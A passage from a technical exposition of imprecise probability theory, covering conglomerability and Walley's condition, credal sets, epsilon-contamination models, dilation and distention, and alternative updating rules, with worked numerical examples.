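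Miranda and colleagues give a case in which the restriction hides a conflict. The possibilities are the whole numbers, and the cells are the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. Someone accepts the trade "win a euro on the even number, lose a euro on the odd one" for any single pair and any finite collection of pairs, but refuses it for all pairs at once. This looks like the pattern that conglomerability was meant to exclude, but the person's lower prevision passes Walley's condition because they would pay nothing for a ticket on any particular pair. The lower prevision records only their limiting prices, which don't show their willingness to trade within a pair. Berti and colleagues and Miranda and Zaffalon therefore prefer to state conglomerability for the set of acceptable gambles, where such a conflict is visible.

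### A credal set that passes although no member does

Walley's Example 6.6.9 uses only two probabilities, both similar to Dubins's belief. The possibilities are the positive and negative whole numbers. The test reveals the absolute value of the number but not its sign, so the cells are the pairs {n, −n}.

| | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of n | 2^−(n+1) | 0 |
| Probability of −n | 0 | 3^−n |
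| All positive numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All negative numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Positive", given {n, −n} | 1 | 0 |

Q1 is Dubins's belief relabeled so that the number drawn is positive under E and negative under the rival. Q2 reverses the roles, and the probabilities of the negative numbers shrink by a factor of three at each step. Q1 and Q2 could be the beliefs of two advisers who agree that a fair coin determined the sign but disagree about which sign has the thinly spread lottery.

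Neither adviser's belief is conglomerable. Whichever pair comes up, the probability of "positive" goes from 1/2 to 1 under Q1 and from 1/2 to 0 under Q2. The credal set containing Q1, Q2 and all their mixtures gives "positive" a probability of exactly 1/2 before conditioning, because all its members agree on that value. In every cell, the set gives "positive" the interval from 0 to 1.

The credal set satisfies Walley's condition. For any gamble f,

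L(Bn f) = min{2^−(n+1) × f(n), 3^−n × f(−n)}.

This is non-negative only if f(n) and f(−n) are both non-negative. A gamble that is acceptable on every pair therefore cannot lose anywhere, so it is acceptable under any belief. Every cell counts, because the lower probability of {n, −n} is the smaller of 2^−(n+1) and 3^−n, which is positive.

The credal set passes because conditioning leaves it vacuous. After conditioning on any pair, you would pay at most the lower of a gamble's two possible payoffs, and nobody can exploit prices that cautious. Miranda and colleagues prove more generally that if the conditional beliefs are vacuous in every cell, the lower prevision satisfies Walley's condition, and so does any lower prevision that never exceeds it.

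It remains to check the mixtures, since one of them might have been conglomerable. Let P = λQ1 + (1 − λ)Q2, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Then

P(positive | {n, −n}) = λ / (λ + 2(1 − λ)(2/3)^n).

The term (2/3)^n shrinks to zero, so this probability approaches 1 for large n. In distant pairs, the negative number is much less probable than the positive one because 3^−n shrinks faster than 2^−n. But for small n the probability can be well below 1/2, so "positive" may satisfy de Finetti's formula. Walley's event avoids this by including the first few negative numbers.

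Take λ = 1/2, and let C be the event that the number is positive or is one of the negative numbers from −1 to −6. In the first six pairs, C is certain. From the seventh pair on, C has the same probability as "positive", which is at least 0.89. Before the test, Q1 gives C a probability of 1/2, because it gives each negative number probability zero, and Q2 gives C a probability of 0.999. The mixture therefore gives C about 0.75, although learning any pair would raise this to at least 0.89. The same construction works for any other λ above zero if C includes enough negative numbers to bring its probability after every test outcome to at least 1 − λ/4, while its probability before the test stays at or below 1 − λ/2.

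This result is hard to reconcile with a common reading of a credal set, that one of its members is the right probability but we do not know which. If the right probability must also be conglomerable, then no member of Walley's set could be right, even though the set as a whole passes. Pelessoni and Vicig count this among the drawbacks of Walley's theory. Williams's theory does not require conglomerability, and in it every coherent lower prevision is the lowest value over single probabilities that are coherent in the same sense, so this reading remains possible.

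A set whose members all fail can pass only if the later beliefs are imprecise. Miranda and Zaffalon (2013), in *Computing the Conglomerable Natural Extension*, prove that if the members all agree within each cell, the lower prevision satisfies Walley's condition exactly when it is the lower envelope (the lowest value for each gamble) of single probabilities that satisfy it. In the coin example, the members agree in every cell that E is certain and none of them passes, so by this theorem the set cannot pass either.

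Walley did not insist on a vacuous pass. In a passage that Martin quotes, he warned that the generalised Bayes rule can give very imprecise results. He thought it the only reasonable strategy for someone who relies on nothing but their present assessments, but considered other strategies equally valid for someone with further assessments to use. In the example, a judgement about how the sign relates to the size of the number would be a further assessment, but the two advisers share no such judgement in their present prices.

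### One per cent of ignorance

Disagreement as complete as that between Q1 and Q2 is not necessary for a pass. In a second invented example, you are 99% committed to Dubins's belief P, with its fair coin, and for the other 1% you have no idea what is going on. Your lower prevision is

L(f) = 0.99 × P(f) + 0.01 × (the lowest value of f).

The credal set consists of all probabilities 0.99P + 0.01R, where R can be any probability. Statisticians call this an ε-contamination model, here with ε = 0.01. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) identifies it with what Walley called a linear-vacuous mixture.

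Today E has a lower probability of 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495 and an upper probability of 0.505. After the number n, the lower probability comes from the member whose R puts all its weight on "rival and n":

L(E | n) = (0.99 × 2^−(n+1)) / (0.99 × 2^−(n+1) + 0.01).

This is an instance of the general formula for such models in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024). The upper probability is 1 for every n, since P assigns probability 0 to "rival and n" and R can do the same.

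| Number drawn | Lower probability of E |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.00005 |

Under P alone, all of these would be 1. A low number is still strong evidence for E, because P gives "E and 1" a probability of 1/4, and 1% of ignorance changes little. But P gives "E and 10" a probability of only about 0.0005. The ignorance is twenty times larger than that, and all of it may be assigned to the rival.

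Walley's condition now holds. To prove it, let Bn be the cell for the number n, and suppose that L(Bn f) ≥ 0 for every n. Let m(n) be the most that f can lose in Bn, or 0 if it cannot lose there.

1. The lowest value of Bn f is −m(n), so L(Bn f) = 0.99 × P(Bn f) − 0.01 × m(n). As this is not negative, P(Bn f) ≥ m(n)/99.
2. P(Bn f) is at most P(n) times the highest value of f, and P(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. By step 1, m(n) must shrink to zero as well. Far enough out, f can lose only a negligible amount, so the probability that belongs to no particular number cannot pull P(f) below the sum of the P(Bn f). Hence P(f) is at least the sum of all the m(n), divided by 99.
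3. The lowest value of f is no lower than minus the largest m(n). Therefore L(f) is at least 0.01 times the difference between the sum of the m(n) and the largest of them, and this difference cannot be negative.

Dubins's belief by itself goes wrong at step 2. Under P alone, buying E for 90 cents is acceptable for every number n, yet you can still lose the 90 cents however large n is. With the 1% included, L(E | n) falls below 0.9 from n = 3 on, so you would no longer accept the deal for those numbers.

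We can also check the inequality L(f) ≥ L(f*) directly, with f as the event E. The gamble f* pays the amounts in the table. If the coin selects the rival, the number almost certainly exceeds any given limit, so f* pays almost nothing. The expected value of f* under P is about 0.448, and L(f*) is 0.99 times this, or 0.443. This is less than L(f) = 0.495, so the inequality holds.

After the test, this set remains much more informative than the one in Walley's example. If the number is 5 or less, E's lower probability goes up. The conditional beliefs approach vacuity only for large numbers, which is enough for the set to pass.

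I would be wrong, however, to treat such a pass as a certificate for P.

The proof requires only that the probabilities P assigns to the cells add up to at most 1, so it works for any finitely additive probability and any positive share of ignorance. It also works for credal sets if super-additivity replaces additivity, including the failing set with the uncertain coin. Every belief that fails therefore has passing beliefs arbitrarily close to it.

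### Envelopes, limits and mixtures

If we reduce the ignorance from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and so on, each lower prevision in the sequence satisfies Walley's condition, but their limit, P, does not. Berti and colleagues cite Walley's book for the general result that a limit of conglomerable lower previsions need not be conglomerable.

The first number that would lower E's lower probability rises slowly as the share of ignorance shrinks. It is 6 when the share is 1% and 19 when it is one part in a million. There is always such a number unless the share is exactly zero.

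If several lower previsions satisfy Walley's condition, so does their lower envelope L, which gives each gamble the lowest value that any of them gives it (Walley's Theorem 6.9.3). Suppose L(Bn) > 0 and L(Bn f) ≥ 0 for every n. The same then holds for each of the lower previsions, since none of them is below L. Each therefore accepts the pieced-together gamble, and so does L. So a credal set built from countably additive probabilities always passes. The converse is false, because the two advisers' envelope passes although neither adviser does.

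Mixtures of probabilities can fail conglomerability, as Dubins's mixture of two lotteries showed. Miranda and Zaffalon's 2013 paper gives an example in which the two probabilities being mixed are more alike. The cells are again the pairs {n, −n}.

The first belief gives the pairs with n = 1, 3, 5, ... the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to 2/3, and divides each of them equally between n and −n. It spreads the remaining 1/3 thinly over the positive even numbers. The second belief gives the same probabilities to the pairs with n = 2, 4, 6, ..., again divided equally between n and −n, and spreads the remaining 1/3 thinly over the positive odd numbers.

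Both beliefs assign probability 1/3 to "negative", and both satisfy Walley's condition. For the first belief, only the odd pairs matter for the condition, and the belief is countably additive on those pairs. The third of its probability that is spread thinly lies entirely in pairs to which it gives probability zero.

In a half-and-half mixture, every pair has positive probability, because any pair with probability zero under one belief has positive probability under the other. Within each pair, n and −n are equally probable. The probability of "negative" therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever pair the test reveals, so the mixture fails conglomerability.

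How a panel of experts' opinions are combined can therefore determine whether the result satisfies Walley's condition. If each expert's belief satisfies the condition, so does the credal set that keeps all their opinions, but averaging those opinions into one probability may produce a belief that does not.

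## A fair coin that makes a sharp belief vague

In the three prisoners puzzle, either answer from the guard widened the interval for X's chance of parole. The standard example of dilation is even simpler and uses only a fair coin and an event you know very little about.

Let G be the event that an unfamiliar start-up survives for five years, and suppose your probability for G ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone will toss a fair coin that has no connection with the company. Let E be the event that either the start-up survives and the coin lands heads, or the start-up fails and the coin lands tails. The start-up is invented, but Pedersen and Wheeler work through an example with the same structure and numbers.

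### Before and after the toss

Every member of your credal set gives G some probability g between 0.1 and 0.9 and treats the coin as independent of G. Each member therefore gives

P(E) = 1/2 × g + 1/2 × (1 − g) = 1/2.

The unknown g cancels, so your probability for a match is exactly 1/2. But if the coin lands heads, there is a match only if the start-up survives, so P(E | heads) = g. If the coin lands tails, there is a match only if the start-up fails, so P(E | tails) = 1 − g.

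| g | E before the toss | E after heads | E after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After either result, the probability interval for E runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the toss, you would buy or sell a ticket that pays one euro if E is true for about 50 cents. Afterwards, you would pay at most 10 cents for it and want at least 90 cents to sell it.

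The span condition holds because 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The member condition also holds, because each row's two later probabilities average 0.5. The no-certain-drop condition fails, because the lower probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 however the coin lands. Walley's condition holds automatically in a finite partition. We can also check it directly as L(f) ≥ L(f*), which *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) calls the conglomerative property. Tomorrow's buying price for the ticket is certain to be 10 cents, so L(f*) is 10 cents, which is less than today's buying price, L(f), of 50 cents.

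Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, set this kind of condition beside its mirror image:

- If a deal would be acceptable after every result, with some fixed amount to spare, it is acceptable now.
- If a deal would be unacceptable after every result, even with some fixed bonus added, it is unacceptable now.

The first is the span condition for gambles, and the second is the no-certain-drop condition for gambles. They are equivalent for a single probability, because you then always prefer one side of a deal or are indifferent. With a credal set, you can refuse both sides. Buying the ticket for 50 cents is acceptable today, but after either result the purchase has a lower prevision of −40 cents, so you would refuse it even with a 30-cent bonus. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that every case of dilation violates the second condition. They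 find it curious that Walley calls violations of the first incoherent but does not penalise violations of the second. Wasserman considered both unacceptable.

Walley's different treatment of the two has a justification if the probabilities are prices. The person with the uncertain coin in the previous section sold a ticket for 61 cents and was certain to buy it back for 99. Nobody can do this to you with the start-up, because after the toss you simply stop trading at most prices. Gong and Meng agree that dilation is fairly harmless on this reading. They think it more troubling if the interval is meant as an estimate of some true probability, since people usually collect data to make such an estimate tighter. (Whether you should turn down a free look at the coin is a separate question, for a later section.)

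### Disagreement about what the coin indicates

The members of the credal set agree about E and about the coin, but not about how the two are related. If g is below 0.5, heads is evidence against a match and tails is evidence for one. If g is above 0.5, it is the other way round. Pedersen and Wheeler measure the relation by the ratio

S = P(E and heads) / (P(E) × P(heads)),

which is 1 when E and heads are independent, less than 1 when heads counts against E and more than 1 when it counts in favour. Here S = (g/2)/(1/4) = 2g, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8.

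The coin is thus independent of G under every member, but independent of E only under the member with g = 0.5. These two claims are easy to confuse, and Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that the most sensational examples of dilation in the philosophical literature depend on an equivocation about independence. If the coin were independent of E under every member, each member's probability for E would be the same before and after the toss, and the interval could not widen.

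Constantinos Goutis, in a comment printed with the 1994 paper, located the ignorance in the joint event "E and heads". Its probability is g/2, which can be anything from 0.05 to 0.45 even before the coin toss. The probability of "E and tails" is (1 − g)/2, so the two always add up to 1/2 and the probability of E alone is precise. Wasserman and Seidenfeld accepted the point in their reply. Since conditioning reveals the indeterminacy rather than creating it, they suggested treating dilation as a diagnostic for ignorance hidden in the joint probabilities.

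An example from Gong and Meng supports this view. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a clinical trial, and a fair lottery decides which of them gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the lottery, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2 by symmetry. Once you know who received which treatment, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because you have no idea which treatment is better. The 1/2 came from the fairness of the lottery rather than from any medical knowledge, and you can no longer use that fairness once you know the result.

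Sometimes, though, the credal set is at fault. In an example of Walley's, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and one toss may influence the other to an unknown degree and in an unknown direction. Learning the result of one toss then widens the probability of heads on the other from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The extremes come from the hypotheses that the tosses always match and that they always differ. If you know that the tosses are independent, neither hypothesis belongs in the set, and keeping only independence removes the dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation improper when the credal set misrepresents what is known about how the events interact. The dilation in the start-up example is not improper in this sense, because the only thing missing there is knowledge about the start-up.

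### How easily dilation arises

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of when dilation occurs. They showed that the following condition is sufficient for a test to dilate E. For every result B, some member that gives E its lowest present probability gives E a lower probability after conditioning on B, and some member that gives E its highest present probability gives E a higher one. The first member's probability for E starts at L(E) and falls, so L(E | B) must be below L(E), and the upper probability rises for the same reason. In the start-up example, every member gives E a present probability of 1/2, so the members with g = 0.1 and g = 0.9 are enough to satisfy the condition.

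They also proved that, when the credal set contains all mixtures of its members, a test can dilate E only if each result is independent of E under at least one member.

A fair coin can produce dilation from almost any imprecise belief. Suppose that G has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Matching G with a fair coin doesn't cause dilation, because the interval after heads would be 0.6–0.8, which doesn't include 1/2. But suppose a second, biased coin lands heads with probability 0.7, independently of everything else. The event "G happens and the biased coin lands heads" then has a probability between 0.42 and 0.56. If we match this event with the fair coin, the match has probability 1/2 before the fair toss, 0.42–0.56 after heads and 0.44–0.58 after tails. Wasserman and Seidenfeld state the general theorem and conclude that anyone who accepts fair coins and rules out dilation must give up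 imprecise probabilities.

Dilation also affects the models with a small share of complete ignorance, such as the one in the previous section that gave 99% of its weight to Dubins's belief. They dilate any event that is close enough to independent of the test under the main probability P. Suppose that a model has a 1% share of ignorance, and that A has probability 1/2 and is independent of the test under P. The interval for A is 0.495–0.505 before the test. Its width afterwards depends on how many equally likely results the test has under P.

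| Number of possible results | Interval for A after any result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490–0.510 |
| 10 | 0.454–0.546 |
| 100 | 0.249–0.751 |

With a hundred results, P gives each a probability of only 0.01, and the ignorance could add another 0.01 to whichever one occurs. The share of ignorance that made Dubins's belief satisfy Walley's condition can therefore also make a precise belief very vague after a detailed but irrelevant test result.

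Making the credal set smaller does not prevent dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied credal sets that surround the uniform distribution on an interval and treat all parts of the interval alike. Only those defined by a limit on the ratio of a probability density's highest value to its lowest are immune to dilation. The limit can be tight or loose, so immunity depends on the set's shape, not its size. Adding independent coins to the model removes even this immunity, by the theorem above.

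It is less clear how often dilation affects an event that someone cares about. In 1994 Wasserman and Seidenfeld knew of real cases, including one in an expert system and one in statistical prediction, but had no measure of how common they were. They advised that statisticians who work with sets of probabilities need not worry about dilation yet, but should not dismiss it.

### A characterisation and its counterexample

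One of the 1993 conditions is sufficient for dilation and another is necessary, but neither is both. Pedersen and Wheeler tried to give a condition that is both in 2014, and restated their result in more general form in 2015. They claimed that a test dilates E exactly when, for every result B, B is evidence against E according to every member that comes close to the lowest later probability of E, and evidence for E according to every member that comes close to the highest.

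This claim is half right, because dilation does imply the condition. If L(E | B) is below L(E), then any member whose probability for E given B is close enough to L(E | B) also puts it below L(E), and so below that member's present probability for E. B is therefore evidence against E for that member. The same argument with upper probabilities gives a member for which B is evidence for E.

The other half is false. In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) use a credal set made of two probabilities and their mixtures, and a test with two results, B1 and B2.

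| | A before the test | A after B1 | A after B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probability | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Second probability | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

After B1, the first probability gives the lowest value for A, 0.27, down from 0.625, and the second gives the highest, 0.83, up from 0.25. After B2, the roles are reversed. Mixtures close to either probability behave in the same way, so the condition holds. But the test does not dilate A, because the interval for A moves from 0.25–0.625 to 0.27–0.83 after B1, and its lower end rises slightly.

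The condition compares each member's later probability with its own earlier one, whereas dilation depends on the lowest earlier probability of any member. A fall from 0.625 to 0.27 is large, but it ends above 0.25, where the other probability started. Nielsen and Stewart trace the mistake to a step in the proof that needs a member whose later probability is close to L(A | B). Pedersen and Wheeler instead supply a member whose earlier probability is close to L(A | B). The 2015 version also restricts how close a member must be to count, and the same example refutes it.

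The condition remains correct when all members agree on the event's present probability, as they do about the start-up and the coin, because each member's earlier value is then also the lowest. For tests with two results, Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given a necessary and sufficient condition. In the case of two probabilities and their mixtures, they interpret it as requiring the members' disagreement about how the event depends on the test to be large relative to their disagreement about the event itself.

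### When the whole set spreads out

Dilation concerns one event. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen ask whether a test can also increase disagreement overall. They measure the distance between two probabilities by the largest difference in their values for any one event, and the size of a credal set by the largest distance between any two of its members. Distention occurs when every possible result would increase that size.

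In the start-up example, dilation occurs without distention. Before the toss, the members with g = 0.1 and g = 0.9 already differ by 0.8 about the start-up's survival, and they differ by no more than that on any other event. After either result, the largest difference is still 0.8. The toss only extends to E the difference that the members already had about G.

Distention can also occur without dilation. The following example has four possibilities, and the test reveals whether the true one is among the first two or the last two.

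| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Before the test, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. If the test shows that one of the first two possibilities is true, the probabilities of possibility 1 become 1/3 and 1/2, a difference of 0.17. If it shows that one of the last two is true, the probabilities of possibility 3 become 1/7 and 1/4, a difference of 0.11. The disagreement grows whatever the result, yet no test on these four possibilities dilates any event. Stewart and Nielsen give a third example in which one test causes both dilation and distention.

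They chose this distance because David Blackwell and Lester Dubins used it in a well-known 1962 theorem about how people with different starting beliefs come to agree as they share more evidence. The start-up example shows that dilation is not the opposite of that convergence, as other writers had presented it, since the distance between the members stays the same. Distention is a better candidate for the opposite in the short run. It means someone could design an experiment that leaves a panel of experts further from consensus whatever the result.

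But the choice of measure matters, because the pair in the table moves closer together after either result under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Stewart and Nielsen advise caution about drawing general lessons from either phenomenon.

### Changing the updating rule

These examples all use the generalised Bayes rule, but dilation also occurs in the start-up example under Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. The highest probability of "E and heads" is 0.45, and heads always has probability 0.5, so Dempster's rule gives E an upper probability of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 after heads. The same calculation for "not E" gives E a lower probability of 0.1. The Geometric rule gives the same interval. The theory of belief functions does not cover this credal set, but the formulas still work. The three rules can differ only if the probability of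 the observed result is itself imprecise.

Gong and Meng discuss an example like this from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer is about to fight the greatest wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. You know nothing about the boxer's chances or about any relation between the fight and the coin. A witness to both then tells you whether they "matched", meaning that the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. The probabilities after the report are the same whether the witness says yes or no.

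| | Before the report | Generalised Bayes rule | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Boxer won | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

Under Dempster's rule, the highest probability of "heads and a match" is 1/2 and the highest probability of a match is 1, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 and does not dilate. But the same calculation gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2, even though you knew nothing about the fight and either report would have led to the same number. The span condition fails because the later intervals lie strictly inside the earlier one. Gong and Meng call this contraction and find it as unsettling as dilation.

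They also prove that the generalised Bayes interval always contains the intervals from the other two rules, so it dilates whenever either of them does. For belief functions and a somewhat wider class of models, a two-outcome test that causes dilation under the Geometric rule causes contraction under Dempster's rule, and vice versa. Neither the generalised Bayes rule nor the Geometric rule can sharpen a vacuous belief about an event (complete ignorance) by conditioning on a result with positive lower probability. Dempster's rule can, but it can also lead to a sure loss. None of the three rules therefore both avoids sure loss and can sharpen a vacuous belief.

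Other proposals are more radical. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always used the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but conflicts with conditioning. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further levels of confidence above the credal set, and its solution to dilation rests partly on a conjecture. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as a reason to explore rules that can narrow the interval whatever the result. Such a rule violates the span condition if it raises the lower probability by at least some fixed amount after every result. According to *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025), no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise model.

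## Several tests of one system: combining partitions and repairing a failure

The examples so far involve one test at a time, but engineers usually examine a system in several ways. They may run a pump at high pressure, measure its vibration and then open it to look for wear. Each test divides the same possibilities into a different partition, and the engineers must decide what to believe after each possible result. Lévy's pairs showed that two tests can impose incompatible requirements on a single probability. The meaning of compatibility is less obvious for imprecise beliefs, and Walley's definition misses some conflicts.

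### Five axioms for acceptable deals

Lower previsions record only limiting prices. For several tests it is easier to start from the set D of all gambles that someone would accept, which theorists call desirable gambles. Williams proposed four axioms for such a set, and Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, give them names:

1. Accepting partial gains: D contains every gamble that can win something and cannot lose.
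2. Avoiding the status quo: D does not contain the gamble that always pays zero.
3. Additivity: if D contains f and g, it contains f + g.
4. Positive homogeneity: if D contains f, it contains every positive multiple of f.

Together the axioms exclude every gamble whose payoff is never positive. If D contained such a gamble f, with a negative payoff in some outcome, it would also contain −f by the first axiom. It would then contain their sum, the zero gamble, which the second axiom excludes.

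The set D determines prices both before and after any test. L(f) is the upper limit of the prices μ for which D contains f − μ, and L(f | B) is the upper limit of the prices μ for which D contains B(f − μ), the purchase that is called off if B does not occur.

The fifth axiom refers to a partition:

5. Conglomerability: if, for every cell B, the piece Bf either belongs to D or is zero everywhere, then f itself belongs to D or is zero everywhere.

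Conglomerability follows from additivity when the partition is finite. With several tests, it must hold for each test's partition. Miranda and colleagues prove that it then also holds for any partition that takes some of its cells from one test and the rest from others. Walley required it for every possible partition, which is a much stronger condition.

### Finite sums and infinite sums

Suppose you have announced the prices you would pay after each result of each test. As before, f − f* is the deal of buying f at the price you would quote after the result. It consists of one piece, B(f − L(f | B)), for each cell B. You accept every piece, at least when any positive bonus, however small, is added.

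Williams counted f − f* as acceptable only if f is zero outside finitely many cells, which makes the deal a finite sum, whereas Walley accepted it for every f. This is the only formal difference between their theories when both are stated for partitions.

Both theories then check the announced prices in the same way. Choose one gamble for each test, f1 to fm. Add up the deals, and subtract the purchase of some gamble g at its announced price in some cell C:

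(f1 − f1*) + ... + (fm − fm*) − C(g − L(g | C)).

The cells involved are C and, for each test, every cell in which the gamble chosen for that test is nonzero somewhere. The prices are jointly coherent in Walley's sense if, for every such choice, the highest value of the total is at least zero in at least one of the cells involved. If the total were below zero by some margin in all of them, the deals you already accept would justify a higher price for g in C than the one you announced. Williams's version is the same except that each chosen gamble must be zero outside finitely many cells.

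Dubins's belief illustrates the difference. We can treat the present as a test with only one result, so that C is the whole space. Let g and f1 both be the ticket on lottery E. Its price is 1/2 now and 1 after any number, so the total is

(E − 1) − (E − 1/2) = −1/2,

whatever happens. Walley's theory therefore rejects the belief. Under Williams's restriction, f1 must be zero for all numbers above some limit. If the rival lottery draws a number above that limit, the total is +1/2, so this choice reveals no conflict. Dubins's belief is in fact coherent in Williams's sense.

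### Two machines, two tests

Walley meant his theory to include the consequences of conglomerability. In *Conglomerable coherence*, Miranda and Zaffalon show that joint coherence leaves some of them out. Their construction can start from any belief that fails Walley's condition, provided its credal set has a conglomerable member that gives every cell positive probability. The lotteries supply a simple example of such a belief.

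Imagine two identical machines, left and right. Each tosses its own coin to choose between lottery E and the rival, and then draws a number from the chosen lottery. All you know about either coin is that it selects E with a probability of at least 0.4. Someone will use one of the machines, and there are two ways to learn about the outcome:

- The machine test reveals which machine it was, but not the number. After either result, E has a probability between 0.4 and 1.
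- The number test reveals the number, but not the machine. After any number, you are certain that it came from E and have no opinion about the machine.

These beliefs are jointly coherent. Consider someone who is certain that the left machine will be used and that its coin will select E. This person's present belief is countably additive and gives every result positive probability except "right". If the machine test shows "right", the person uses the range from 0.4 to 1. Miranda and Zaffalon prove that beliefs after two tests are jointly coherent if they fit a present belief that gives at most one result lower probability zero, so this person's beliefs are jointly coherent. The same is true of someone with the same beliefs but with left and right exchanged. Walley proved that if two people's beliefs are each jointly coherent, taking the lower of their prices for every gamble preserves joint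 coherence. Here, those lower prices are yours.

Yet no set of desirable gambles that satisfies all five axioms can produce these prices.

1. Take the deal of buying a ticket on E for 90 cents if the number is n, and doing nothing otherwise. After "left", its lower prevision is 0.4 × 2^−n × 0.1 euros, which is positive. D must therefore contain this deal in the form that is void unless the left machine is used.
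2. The same holds for every n. By conglomerability in the partition by numbers, D contains the deal of buying the ticket for 90 cents whatever the number, again void unless the left machine is used.
3. Hence L(E | left) is at least 0.9. But the announced value is 0.4.

Any price below a euro would do in place of 90 cents, so the axioms require certainty about E after "left".

Walley's check does not find this. Let f be the deal in step 2. After any number, f is worth 10 cents if the machine was the left one and nothing if it was the right one, so your price for f is zero and f − f* equals f. Subtracting the purchase of E for 40 cents, which is void unless the left machine is used, leaves a total of −50 cents for the left machine and zero for the right. The total is negative throughout the cell "left", but the cell for each number includes both machines, so the total reaches zero there, which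 is enough for joint coherence.

Miranda and Zaffalon therefore define a stricter condition, conglomerable coherence. It requires that some set of desirable gambles satisfy the first four axioms, satisfy the fifth for each test, and produce the announced prices. They regard Walley's theory as an approximation to the theory based on this condition.

### When the approximation is exact

The example depends on results with lower probability zero. Suppose that some present belief L fits your beliefs after both tests, and let f still be the 90-cent deal. Since f − f* = f, the number test requires L(f) ≥ 0. By the generalised Bayes rule, the corresponding 40-cent deal has a lower prevision of exactly zero. The 90-cent deal is the 40-cent deal minus a further 50 cents if the left machine is used, so

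0 ≤ L(f) ≤ 0 − 0.5 × L(left).

So L(left) = 0, and by the same argument L(right) = 0. You can combine these beliefs only if you would pay nothing today for a ticket on either machine. Miranda and Zaffalon prove more generally that beliefs after several tests are conglomerably coherent whenever they fit a present belief that gives every result of every test positive lower probability.

The gap also closes when the partitions are nested, meaning that each one refines the one before it. Tests run in sequence produce nested partitions if the record keeps all earlier results. For example, after a pressure test, the cells for a pump are "pass" and "fail". After a vibration test as well, they are "pass, pass", "pass, fail", "fail, pass" and "fail, fail", and each lies inside one of the earlier two. A log that records only the total number of passes does not produce nested partitions, because "one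 pass" after two tests is compatible with either result of the pressure test. Two teams that test the same pump without seeing each other's results do not produce them either.

For nested partitions, joint coherence and conglomerable coherence are equivalent, and it is enough to check each test against the one immediately before it. Suppose you learn which machine was used and then learn the number too. After "left", the lower probability of E is 0.4, but after "left" and any number, E is certain. Buying the ticket on E at tomorrow's price of 1 therefore yields E − 1. The lower prevision of this deal after "left" is −0.6, but joint coherence requires it to be at least zero, so the beliefs are not jointly coherent. Keeping the full record ensures that Walley's check will detect a failure of conglomerability, although it does not repair the failure.

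### The least committal repair

If a belief fails Walley's condition for some test, we can look for the most cautious belief that satisfies it and still accepts every deal the original accepts. Miranda and colleagues call this the conglomerable natural extension. It is the smallest lower prevision that satisfies the condition and is nowhere below L. We get its credal set by removing members from the original one. The 2015 paper *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* compares the extension to deductive closure in logic, which adds to a set of premises exactly what follows from them.

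If any conglomerable lower prevision lies above L, then a smallest one exists, because lower envelopes preserve the condition. The difficulty is finding it. Walley's own method of extending a belief amounts to the following round:

1. Use the generalised Bayes rule to work out the later prices f*.
2. Remove every member P that gives f − f* a negative expected value for some gamble f.

One round is enough for a single machine whose coin selects E with a probability w between 0.4 and 1. E is certain once you have seen any number, so the deal E − 1 is then worth 0, but the member with probability w values it at w − 1 beforehand. This is negative unless w = 1, so the repair raises your lower probability for E from 0.4 to 1 before you have seen any number. One round is also enough whenever all the members agree within each cell, if the extension exists.

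In other cases, removing members changes the prices after the test. With fewer members, the lowest conditional expectations can rise, and a member acceptable at the old prices may be unacceptable at the new ones. In 2011, Miranda and colleagues found a belief of this kind that needs two rounds, so Walley's method stops too early for it. Two years later, Miranda and Zaffalon found one for which no finite number of rounds is enough.

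The example again concerns a whole number with a plus or minus sign, and the test reveals its size but not its sign. Under every member of the credal set, the size comes from lottery E with probability 1/2 and from the rival otherwise. The sign is positive with probability p if the size came from E, and with probability q = 1.5 × (1 − p) if it came from the rival. Suppose you know only that p is between 0.51 and 0.69.

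The rival gives every particular size probability zero, so after the test the probability of "positive" is p, whatever the size. The value of q affects only the present belief. A member is conglomerable by itself only if p = q, which happens at p = 0.6.

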